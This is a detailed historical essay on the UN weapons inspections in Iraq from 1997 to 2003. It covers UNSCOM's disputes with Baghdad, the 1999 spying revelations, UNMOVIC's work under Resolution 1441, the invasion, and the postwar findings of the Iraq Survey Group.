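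The Council was no longer united behind Butler. It had voted unanimously for access in June 1996 and again in June 1997. On 23 October 1997 it threatened to ban Iraqi officials from traveling if they obstructed inspectors, but five members abstained: China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia. Six days later Iraq imposed conditions on UNSCOM's work, and on 13 November it expelled the American inspectors. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the abstentions encouraged Baghdad. If so, Iraq overreached, because the Council imposed the travel ban unanimously. Butler pulled out most of his staff, and Russia negotiated their return a week later.

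The respite ended in January 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating with one team because it had too many American and British members, and Aziz confirmed that eight presidential sites were closed to inspectors. The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq.

In February UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent surveyors to find out what the eight sites were. Their report, also reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, describes walled estates covering about 31.5 square kilometers in all and containing guesthouses, villas and artificial lakes with decorative islands. The lakes covered about a third of the area. Only the Republican Palace in Baghdad had large office buildings.

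Annan then went to Baghdad himself, and on 23 February he and Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding in which Iraq again promised unrestricted access. A special group of UNSCOM and IAEA experts and senior diplomats would inspect the eight sites. At least two diplomats had to accompany each team as observers, which gave Iraq outside witnesses. UNSCOM or the IAEA still chose the experts and the team's leader, so Iraq had no veto. The existing rules applied everywhere else. The Council endorsed the agreement unanimously and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences".

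The agreement opened sites that Iraq had vowed to keep closed, without the use of military force. But it made surprise visits to the palaces almost impossible, because diplomats had to be appointed and assembled first. Inspectors toured all eight sites in late March and early April 1998. They found no banned weapons, and many buildings were nearly empty because Iraq had removed documents and computers. Iraqi officials said they had done this in case of an American attack. The palaces had been the subject of public argument for six months by then, so the empty rooms were weak evidence for or against Iraq having kept anything banned there.

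On 6 May Butler reported that Iraq had allowed enough access to sites for the Council to end the travel ban but was still withholding records, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (October 1998).

### The end of cooperation

In June 1998 Butler and Aziz agreed on a six-week schedule of work, which Butler hoped would lead to a final report on Iraq's disarmament. On 18 July a chief inspector found a document on chemical munitions at Iraqi Air Force headquarters. An Iraqi official took it from her after she had looked at it only briefly.

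When Butler returned in early August, Aziz told him that Iraq would never hand the document over. He demanded that Butler report at once that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler said he did not have the evidence, and Aziz called further talks "useless". On 5 August Iraq suspended all disarmament work with UNSCOM and said it would tolerate only routine monitoring of factories.

The dispute stemmed from the weapons that Iraq had destroyed in secret in 1991. UNSCOM would not certify the destruction without more records, and Iraq said it had none. If Iraq was hiding records, it could have satisfied UNSCOM on some points within days, but if it really had destroyed them along with the weapons, it could never satisfy UNSCOM.

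In September the Council responded by canceling its regular sanctions reviews until Iraq backed down, which took away the only reason Iraq had ever had to cooperate. On 30 October the Council agreed on terms for a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance, but the next day Iraq ended all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring. Iraq let the IAEA continue monitoring, provided the agency worked independently of UNSCOM. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that the Council unanimously condemned the decision but still offered the review if Iraq reversed it. Iraq did so in mid-November, when an American air attack was apparently only hours away, and the inspectors returned.

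### Two accounts of December 1998

According to Butler, he gave Iraq one last test and it failed. On 15 December he reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. It had withheld documents and turned inspectors away from an office of the ruling Baath Party in Baghdad, although most visits to monitored factories had gone smoothly. The IAEA reported the same day that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. Butler withdrew his staff on American advice. On 16 December, while the Council was discussing his report, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, called Operation Desert Fox.

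Butler told Scoblic (1999) in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* that he was surprised when the attack began and had not known what Washington would decide. He answered "Not my call" when asked whether force had been necessary.

Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the concealment inspections before resigning in August, said that Butler had chosen the final inspections to provoke a refusal that would justify bombing. Butler replied that Ritter had a habit of describing meetings he hadn't attended, including one between Butler and the US secretary of state that never took place.

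That reply weakens Ritter's credibility but does not settle the charge, and Ritter had left UNSCOM months before the inspections in question. Butler had a sound reason to inspect sites where he expected trouble, because he could not have tested Iraq's promise by visiting cooperative factories. He may well have written his report honestly while American officials planned their attack around it. The public evidence does not establish that he designed the inspections to fail.

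The bombing in December 1998 ended the inspections, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In 1996 it had been regularly monitoring more than 250 sites there with cameras, chemical sensors and resident staff.

### Sanctions and the divided Council

Butler divided the Council of 1999 into three camps. Russia, China, France and Malaysia wanted to end the Iraq crisis. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands insisted that Iraq still had to disarm. The rest wanted a diplomatic way out, though they privately admitted that doubts about Iraq's weapons remained. Butler attributed the first camp's position mainly to unease about a world with one superpower, along with economic interests in the region. He was hardly a neutral judge, and he gave less weight to another reason, the harm sanctions were doing to ordinary Iraqis, though he too said that sanctions "seem to hurt the wrong people".

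The embargo ruined the incomes of Iraqis who had no say over missile records. In 1995 the Council allowed Iraq to sell some oil for food and medicine, and in February 1998 it raised the limit to $5.256 billion every 180 days. By then many people believed that sanctions had killed half a million children. One source of that figure was a 1995 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which estimated 567,000 child deaths. Sarah Zaidi, who co-wrote the study, re-interviewed families, could not confirm many of the deaths, and withdrew the estimate in 1997. A survey published in 1999 by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seemed to support a similar figure.

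In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared UNICEF's 1999 survey with three large surveys from after Saddam's fall. The later surveys showed no great rise in child deaths during the 1990s, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the 1999 data. Iraqis did suffer hardship, but the most quoted measure of it was false. Nobody on the Council could have known this in the late 1990s, and the figures made it steadily harder to defend an embargo whose purpose had shrunk to finding a few missing shells and papers.

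### The Amorim panel's verdict

In January 1999 the Council asked a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to judge how far Iraq had disarmed. The panel reported on 27 March. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, quotes its main finding, that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated". Important questions remained in most weapons categories, especially biological weapons. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own organizations' work.

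UNSCOM's reports of 1997 and 1998, including the April edition of the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), show what lay behind both halves of that verdict:

| Program | Destroyed or accounted for | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles; at least 43 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed itself | Seven Iraqi-built missiles; remains of about 50 conventional warheads; missile fuel |
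| Chemical | Over 38,000 munitions, 690 tons of warfare agents and 3,000 tons of ingredients, all destroyed under supervision | 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost; the amount of VX nerve agent it had made |
| Biological | The Al Hakam plant, and equipment from two other sites | Quantities of weapons, germ agents and growth media, none of which experts could verify |

The panel wanted future monitoring to be, "if anything, more intrusive" than before. After press reports of American spying through UNSCOM, it also recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. It left the Council to decide how to persuade Iraq to admit inspectors.

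## How intelligence agencies used and supplied the inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any building in Iraq, but they needed to know which ones to search. Iraq's declarations could not help them find what Iraq had left out, and UNSCOM had no satellites or secret agents of its own. It relied on intelligence from governments, including one that openly wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. By 1999 the arrangement had badly damaged UNSCOM's reputation.

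### What governments lawfully supplied

*The Washington Post* observed in *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) that inspectors had always relied on leads from satellites and defectors, and were running out of them. David Kay, who led the search for the calutrons, told the documentary series Frontline in *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubted he would have found anything without such help.

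Ekeus wrote in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that more than thirty governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. Giving it was lawful because the Security Council had called on all states to assist the inspectors.

The most valuable regular help came from the American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane that flew over Iraq once or twice a week from a base in Saudi Arabia. It carried UN insignia, and its American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekeus explained that Iraq might otherwise have hanged a captured pilot as a spy. UNSCOM told Iraq a day or two ahead when and where the plane would enter and leave, but not what it would photograph. Occasionally Iraq refused to acknowledge the notice, and the United States would then fly only under heavy fighter protection. UNSCOM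 had to accept this show of force or let Iraq stop the flights by ignoring the notices.

The plane carried either a camera for detailed pictures of single sites or one that photographed large areas to help find new roads, power lines and buildings. A new ventilation system on a factory roof could be reason enough to send a helicopter for a closer look. Ekeus estimated that the explanation was innocent nine times out of ten.

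The photographs belonged to UNSCOM, but it could not share them with another government without American approval. It had only two photo interpreters, so the United States screened the photographs first. Ritter, who was unhappy with the CIA's analysis, also took photographs to Israel with Ekeus's permission. Israeli analysts could often say who worked in a building or what had been delivered there. In return they saw American pictures, and some officials in Washington strongly disliked this arrangement.

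Israel also supplied tips. In late 1995, according to Frontline, it told Ritter that Iraq had dumped missile parts in the Tigris near Baghdad. UNSCOM hired local divers, who brought up dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes, which keep missiles on course.

Defectors were harder for UNSCOM to handle because it could not protect them or their families. Ekeus still wanted his inspectors to question them in person. He wrote that defectors were "notoriously imprecise about locations and dates", and that someone who had been to the sites could get more precise details from them than an intelligence officer who had not.

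Finally, governments lent people. Butler said in Frontline's *Richard Butler* that many came from defense or intelligence agencies, since a public health ministry does not employ weapons experts. They signed agreements not to disclose what they learned, but Butler assumed that their governments would debrief them when they went home. He told Scoblic that some were passing assessments to their governments while they still worked for him, and he was not referring to Americans. According to Time, the people Russia lent included a senior KGB officer.

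Intelligence agencies also wanted to hear how their tips had turned out, because they could not judge their sources otherwise. Ekeus thought this reasonable as long as UNSCOM dealt with each government separately and kept each exchange secret from the others. The secrecy protected sources, but it left most of the Security Council unable to check what passed between its inspectors and Washington. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's center on weapons proliferation, told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians would "kill it" (*The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, 1999).

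### Four activities called spying

In 1999 people used the word "spying" for four activities that differed in who controlled them and in how good the evidence is.

| Activity | Who controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments gave UNSCOM tips and photographs | UNSCOM decided how to use them | Both chairmen described it openly |
| Inspectors recorded Iraqi security forces' radio traffic, 1996–1997 | UNSCOM, relying on foreign analysts | Ekeus and US officials confirmed it |
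| The United States ran the interception, from March 1998 | The United States | US officials confirmed it; Butler denied handing over control |
| US technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relay, from 1996 | The United States, without telling UNSCOM | Unnamed US officials told the press |

### Inspectors listen in, 1996–1997

After Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM wanted to catch Iraqi guards moving weapons and papers. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces the fullest account of what it did, a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved their use in 1996. The inspectors recorded coded traffic among the organizations that guarded Saddam, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

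The listening was part of a tactic Ritter called "Shake the Tree". A team would arrive somewhere unannounced, a U-2 would photograph any vehicles that left in a hurry, and inspectors would record what the guards said to each other.

According to officials, the recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide banned material. They were good evidence that Iraq was concealing something, but they came too late to help the team at the gate because analysts abroad first had to decode and translate them. Time reported that the British grew tired of thousands of hours of conversation, 99 percent of it useless. Even when analysts heard an order to clear a building, they might not know whether the guards were moving missile documents or the president's private papers.

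Ekeus and Ritter insisted that the UN ran this operation. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ritter said that if his team learned anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". Dumping it would have given Iraq little protection, because the foreign analysts who decoded the recordings had already heard them.

Ekeus said that in early 1997 he briefed Security Council members on the possibility that tracking the weapons would also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. But in September 1996, when the recording had already been going on for months, he had dismissed Iraq's charge of American spying as baseless. He may have been right about UNSCOM's purpose, but foreign agencies were listening to Saddam's guards with the inspectors' help, as Iraq claimed.

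The legal basis for intercepting Iraqi communications was less clear than the basis for the U-2 flights. The letters of May 1991 did not expressly mention interception, and Butler and the US government relied on the Council's general call for assistance. Their argument is plausible, but it would justify almost any method that helped to find weapons.

### The United States takes over, 1998

By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared for the safety of any inspector caught carrying the scanners. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. American officials said the change removed the danger to inspectors. Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out because it wanted the intelligence to itself, though both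 explanations could be true.

The change mattered because UNSCOM could no longer tell what it was missing. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see them. Some UNSCOM officials suspected the NSA of working slowly on purpose to hide how good its system was. To reassure them, American officials arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material, though UNSCOM had much weaker rights to inspect there than it had in Iraq.

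US officials admitted that Washington kept some of the material, including information that might help it destabilize Saddam's government, though they said it had proved of little value. They said UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work. Ritter said the Americans had not briefed UNSCOM once by the time he resigned in August 1998. But he was in a poor position to know, because Washington had cut him off. Officials cited his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given Israel classified information. Ritter replied that his superiors and the US government had approved everything he did.

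Butler told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans. His denial is hard to reconcile with what American officials said two days later, unless he meant only that the new system was not part of UNSCOM. He also told Scoblic that he had begun refusing intelligence operations in 1998, and that UNSCOM therefore used less of this help than in the two previous years. Even if it did, he had lost control of the most sensitive operation.

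### Antennas in the camera relay

UNSCOM's monitoring cameras originally recorded onto tapes, which someone had to drive out and collect. In 1996 American technicians installed a radio relay that sent the pictures straight to Baghdad. On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept communications between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out that, unlike the scanner operation, this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge and sought information that had nothing to do with banned weapons.

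The *Post*'s report relied on unnamed "knowledgeable U.S. officials." The White House would neither confirm nor deny the central allegation. Its spokesman, David Leavy, told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*), but that claim does not fit the operation the *Post* described. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation.

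Ekeus seems to have believed the report. He told Frontline that the operation showed "a fatal lack of judgment", and he wrote in 2002 of "clumsy efforts" by supporting governments to use UNSCOM's listening arrangements for their own purposes. He thought these efforts had yielded nothing of value, but Barton Gellman, one of the *Post*'s reporters, said the antennas had taught the United States a lot about Iraq's military. The operation probably took place, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the interception that officials confirmed.

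Using the antennas was also the hardest of the four activities to defend. UNSCOM had at least decided for itself that the benefits of the scanners justified the risk. But when its chairmen told Iraq and the Council that the cameras were there to watch factories, they had no way of knowing that, because of the antennas, this was only part of the truth.

### What rests on Ritter's word

Some of the most serious charges came from Ritter alone. He said that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992, and that paramilitary specialists from its covert action branch later helped him plan inspections. He said Ekeus knew who these people were but did not discuss it. Ritter also said that when he told Duelfer of his suspicions about one American activity, Duelfer warned him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI.

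Ritter also linked UNSCOM to an attempted coup against Saddam in June 1996. According to CBS News, Ritter claimed in his book that an inspection team in Iraq at the time included nine CIA officials and might have orchestrated the attempt. CBS noted that, according to the *New York Times*, he did not provide proof of all his claims.

Iraq barred inspectors from several Guard bases that month. An inspection there would have been good cover for contact with plotters, but UNSCOM had its own reasons to search the guards. The timing fits either explanation, and it makes Iraq's refusal easier to understand. A government facing a coup would have reason to keep American officials out of its guards' barracks, whether or not it had missiles there.

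### Whether inspections guided the bombing

Ritter also believed that his team's work had helped the United States choose targets for the bombing of December 1998. He said that bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept at a Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit, and that nobody could have known about those places without visiting the site. Butler strongly doubted this, telling Frontline that the Pentagon had a vast range of information and would hardly rely on one source for something as serious as targeting.

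William Arkin, a defense analyst, made a better case in a *Washington Post* article that circulated with Weiner's. He had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. According to Arkin, the folders that UNSCOM put together for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders used by pilots and missile crews. He divided the 100 targets as follows:

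- 49 belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and guard units;
- 35 were part of Iraq's air defenses;
- 13 were connected with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles;
- 3 were Republican Guard bases in the south.

Installations that protected Saddam made up a fifth of the target list. In 1991 the United States had hit only two of them. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, wanted only targets identified with high certainty. That standard would have favored buildings that inspectors had visited or studied.

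The list does not prove where the information came from, because satellites and defectors could have revealed many of the same buildings. Officials conceded to Time that the intercepts could provide details on possible targets, but said that they had helped "only moderately". Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used for "regime-change activities", a phrase that did not clearly cover bombing.

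Arkin's evidence makes it likely that knowledge from inspections influenced the target list, though it was probably not the only source for many targets. A ban on eavesdropping would not prevent this, because inspectors can gather such knowledge without hidden antennas. If an honest inspector draws a plan of a barracks while looking for missile papers, the plan can also be used to bomb the barracks.

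### How officials defended the program

The story became public on 6 January 1999, when the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to listen to Saddam's security services. The *Post* had agreed the previous fall to withhold details of the methods. Within two days, American officials disclosed many of those details to defend themselves.

The US government mainly argued that Iraq had brought this on itself, because the same units guarded the weapons and the president and used the same encrypted frequencies, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about the president's security. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that officials said they had obtained the extra material while helping UNSCOM. A State Department spokesman denied that Americans and UNSCOM staff had ever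 gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime".

The overlap was real, and Butler and Ritter described it in much the same way. It explains why the United States heard Saddam's guards, but not why it kept information that UNSCOM did not need. It also does not explain the antennas, if the *Post* was right about them. Lippman and Goshko (1999) noted in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the State Department's wording did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also served American ends.

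Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anybody. He told Pipes, in *Richard Butler Saddam Husayn Loves the Bomb*, that UNSCOM's relations with intelligence agencies were "absolutely legal" and that he had always asked whether an operation would serve disarmament. As for operations that others might have run behind his back, he said repeatedly that he could not know what he did not know. This was a fair answer to the charge of complicity, but in giving it Butler conceded that he could not vouch for his inspectorate's equipment.

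American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler. The newspapers had reported that Annan had convincing evidence of the spying, but his spokesman said Annan had no evidence of any kind that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence. American officials soon confirmed much of the story.

Iraq had stopped cooperating and the bombing had begun before the disclosures appeared, so they did not end the inspections. Kay blamed Iraq's behavior for UNSCOM's ruin and thought Ritter was distracting attention from that behavior. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Joseph Cirincione, writing in the Carnegie Endowment collection, concluded that UNSCOM eventually lost the Council's support because of its special relationship with Washington and its reported part in espionage.

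### What the reforms cost

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as international civil servants under Resolution 1284. The UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. UNSCOM's borrowed experts had promised much the same. In *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice 2000), Ekeus said that their contracts carried the same obligations as those of other UN field staff. But these experts still had employers at home and expected to return to them.

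The reform made it harder to recruit experts. Only a few countries have people who have designed warheads or produced nerve agents, and most of those people work for governments. UNSCOM could borrow an expert for two weeks, but an expert hired as a UN employee had to leave the government job or take extended leave from it. Resolution 1284 also called for recruiting from the widest possible range of countries. Butler thought that UNSCOM's freedom to ignore geography and choose the best people had been a source of its strength, and he doubted that a body without that freedom could do a serious job. UNSCOM's veterans knew Iraq best but had worked under the old system. According to Ekeus, some people advised Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first chairman, to hire all of them and others to hire none.

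Blix also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. This would make it harder for a government to use inspectors to collect intelligence, but it would also give agencies less reason to help. Jessica Mathews, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment collection's opening chapter, argued that agencies would not keep supplying information without hearing whether it was accurate. If a defector names a warehouse that inspectors find full of tractor parts, an agency that isn't told may go on trusting him and send the inspectors to three more warehouses on his word. Mathews wanted confidential exchanges in both directions, which would have produced better tips but also brought back the private dealings that had made other Council members suspicious.

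In practice, information cannot flow entirely one way. A government that supplies a tip can watch the site by satellite, see when the inspectors arrive and note which trucks leave. Neither reform would have exposed the antennas in the camera relay, which came inside equipment that UNSCOM had accepted as a gift. To guard against such devices, an inspectorate needs its own technicians who can build the equipment or take it apart and check it, but those skills are most common in the agencies it is trying to keep out.

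## Iraq, 2002–2003: full access, invasion and what captured records showed

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, for almost three years, then relented in the autumn of 2002 as the United States prepared for war. The inspectors got quicker and wider access than UNSCOM ever had, but the United States still invaded.

### An offer that Iraq refused

Resolution 1284 of December 1999, which set up UNMOVIC, also changed the terms for sanctions relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), the Council intended to suspend economic sanctions for 120 days once UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported 120 days of full Iraqi cooperation. The Council would have to renew each suspension, so a single veto could bring the sanctions back. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* notes that the Council did not define cooperation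 "in all respects". China's representative asked why Iraq would comply if it could see no light at the end of the tunnel.

Iraq also needed sanctions relief less than before. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam's government had taken in more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels since the early 1990s, mostly through trade agreements with other governments. By the end of 1999 the embargo had nearly collapsed in practice.

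### The Carnegie proposal for inspections backed by troops

In August 2002 the Carnegie Endowment published a plan for what its president, Jessica Mathews, called "coercive inspections". Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, worked out the military side.

The Security Council would authorize a mostly American multinational force and station it around Iraq. Boyd suggested an armored cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The head of UNMOVIC would choose the sites to inspect and decide whether soldiers should accompany the inspectors. During a contested search, Iraqi forces in the region would be forbidden to fly or drive, and the inspection force would attack any unit that did. The head of UNMOVIC could also withdraw the inspectors and have aircraft destroy the site. Boyd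 thought disarmament would take less than two years, but he and Mathews opposed any deadline, which Mathews said would reward Iraq for stalling.

In return, the United States would promise not to invade as long as the inspections were working. Mathews thought the plan depended on this promise, because if Iraq did not believe the promise, "it would have no reason to comply". Washington could keep saying it wanted Saddam gone, as it had said about Cuba's government for forty years.

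The force would have made the promise hard to believe. Boyd wanted it to be small and multinational enough not to look like an invasion force, but able to become one quickly without depending on any foreign contingent. Iraqi generals would surely have noticed the supplies in Kuwait for a much larger army.

### Resolution 1441 and the military build-up

Iraq accepted inspections without conditions at talks in Vienna in the early autumn of 2002 with Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), fixed several weaknesses that Iraq had exploited in the 1990s:

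- The special rules for presidential sites no longer applied.
- Inspectors could freeze a site and the roads around it, and Iraq had to stop all movement there on the ground and in the air.
- They could hold private interviews outside Iraq as well as inside it, and help the person's family to leave the country.
- Iraq had to name everyone who had worked on its banned weapons programs.
- Inspectors could encrypt their communications, and Iraq could not interfere with them.

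The Council found Iraq already in "material breach", gave it a "final opportunity to comply" and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". It did not settle who would decide that the opportunity had passed. France's representative said the text eliminated any automatic use of force. The American representative said nothing in it stopped a state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Because the vote was unanimous, this disagreement was not obvious until the following spring.

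Iraq also had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programs. If Iraq had no weapons, governments convinced that it was hiding some would take a truthful declaration as another lie. Iraq delivered more than 12,000 pages on 7 December. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) found little new in them about banned weapons and described the biological part as essentially a reorganized version of Iraq's 1997 declaration.

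Meanwhile, the United States was moving tens of thousands of troops to the region. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025), a study of how Iraq responded to threats, quotes President George W. Bush's reasoning in February 2002: "Maybe if he thinks we'll overthrow him, he'll change."

### UNMOVIC's record

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for 111 days, from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. The main figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC's own reports and an interview with Blix:

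| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Inspections | 731, at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited |
| Delays | Prompt access "in virtually all cases", and no refusals |
| Private interviews | 14 held out of 54 requested |
| Missiles destroyed | 72 |
| Foreign tips that led to a find | 3, none of them related to weapons of mass destruction |

The IAEA made another 237 inspections at 148 sites and found no evidence of a nuclear weapons program. UNMOVIC had only 84 inspectors in the country at the end of February. They had searched military camps, universities, private houses and presidential sites without notice, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known in advance where they were going. UNSCOM could not have reported this, because Iraq had bugged its rooms and telephones.

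Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that UNMOVIC had faced far fewer difficulties over access than UNSCOM, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". In 2000, Iraq had the same legal duty to open its sites but faced no army on its borders, and it admitted no inspectors.

Pressure did much less to make people talk. None of the first 28 people UNMOVIC asked for a private interview agreed at first. By 7 March, 10 of 38 had accepted, and the final count was 14 of 54, about 26 percent both times. Blix doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak freely, and planned to request interviews abroad. Iraq had also begun to name people who had helped destroy its anthrax in 1991, but the inspectors left before they could question them.

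The missiles were Al Samoud 2s, which Iraq had declared. Experts from six countries concluded that they could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq disagreed but began destroying them on 1 March. Blix told the Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." By 17 March, Iraq had destroyed 72 of them (IAEA, 2003). But Blix reported in June that half of the declared warheads and 98 percent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003).

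Other finds were small or old. Inspectors discovered 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons and 231 illegally imported missile engines. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs at one site in 1991, and it dug up the remains of 104 there while inspectors watched. UNSCOM had already found 24 at the site, which left 29 missing. The excavation supported Iraq's account but could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

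About a dozen countries supplied UNMOVIC with information about sites. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said that inspectors had visited many of these sites and found something in only three cases, one of which was a stash of documents. He had told the Council in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The poor results were also a reason to doubt the intelligence itself, since governments that were sure Iraq had large stockpiles should have been able to direct inspectors to one.

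### Why the invasion went ahead

On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq had been more active since the end of January, but he could not call its cooperation "immediate", as Resolution 1441 required it to be. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". His inspectors had found no mobile or underground weapons plants. He repeatedly warned against assuming that a weapon existed because Iraq could not account for it. He came closest to that conclusion about anthrax. He saw strong indications that Iraq had kept some, but he did not find the evidence compelling.

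The American military timetable did not allow for months of inspections. Pauly writes that the Pentagon told the White House in early 2003 that its troops could not stay at high readiness through the hot summer. Bush and Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, also worried about the consequences of making a threat and not carrying it out. The force that had persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors therefore also limited how long they could stay. A standing force like the one Boyd proposed would have faced the same problem unless governments were willing to rotate its troops and fund it for up to two years.

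Bush may have decided on war before the inspectors arrived. In April 2002 he said publicly that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in July Rice told a State Department official not to bother arguing about it. These remarks don't quite prove that the inspections were a sham, since Bush could have wanted Saddam gone and still accepted his surrender on weapons. But by March 2003 Iraq could no longer avoid an invasion. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country but said privately that American forces would go in even if he left. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

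Scholars still disagree about the motive for the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a "security school", which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a "hegemony school", which stresses the desire to preserve and extend American power. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva takes the security view, arguing that Washington mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If so, the IAEA's negative findings should have mattered a great deal. Blix thought the nuclear case for war was the most important but also the weakest, because Iraq's nuclear infrastructure was gone.

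Blix thought the realistic alternative was continued containment, with inspectors in Iraq and outside pressure on its government. He acknowledged that the Council might tire of containment.

### What the search after the war found

The Iraq Survey Group interviewed captured officials, read government files and visited sites until September 2004. It concluded that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991". It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after that year. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the group when it reported. According to PBS (2004), he had expected to find more, and he called Iraq's readmission of inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles.

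American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. These were left over from the 1980s, before the Gulf War, and were not the active arsenal that Washington had described.

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended, and it found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers. The evidence of his intentions is weaker than the evidence about stockpiles. The group found no written plan for reviving weapons of mass destruction and relied largely on what his lieutenants had understood from his occasional remarks. Many of them were prisoners who feared prosecution.

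Iraq had therefore endured twelve years of sanctions, several bombings and finally an invasion over weapons it had mostly destroyed in the first few months. There are four possible explanations for its behavior.

### A bluff to deter Iran

The first popular explanation was that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group reported that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his weapons had deterred American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. In June 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out.

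A state that is bluffing about having weapons should hint that it has them, but Iraq told everyone that it had none. Pauly found no new evidence for a bluff in the records that American-led forces captured in 2003, which include recordings of Saddam's meetings. In one from 1998, Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw," and worried that they might not believe him. A bluff also cannot easily explain why he let inspectors search the whole country in 2002. Fear of Iran may have made him reluctant to expose his defenses, but that would explain secrecy without a bluff.

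### Protecting Saddam's bodyguards

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s to protect the organizations that kept Saddam alive. This closely fits Iraq's behavior between 1996 and 1998, when it opened hundreds of factories to inspectors but closed guard bases and palaces. Its fears were also reasonable, as the American eavesdropping and the 1998 target list showed.

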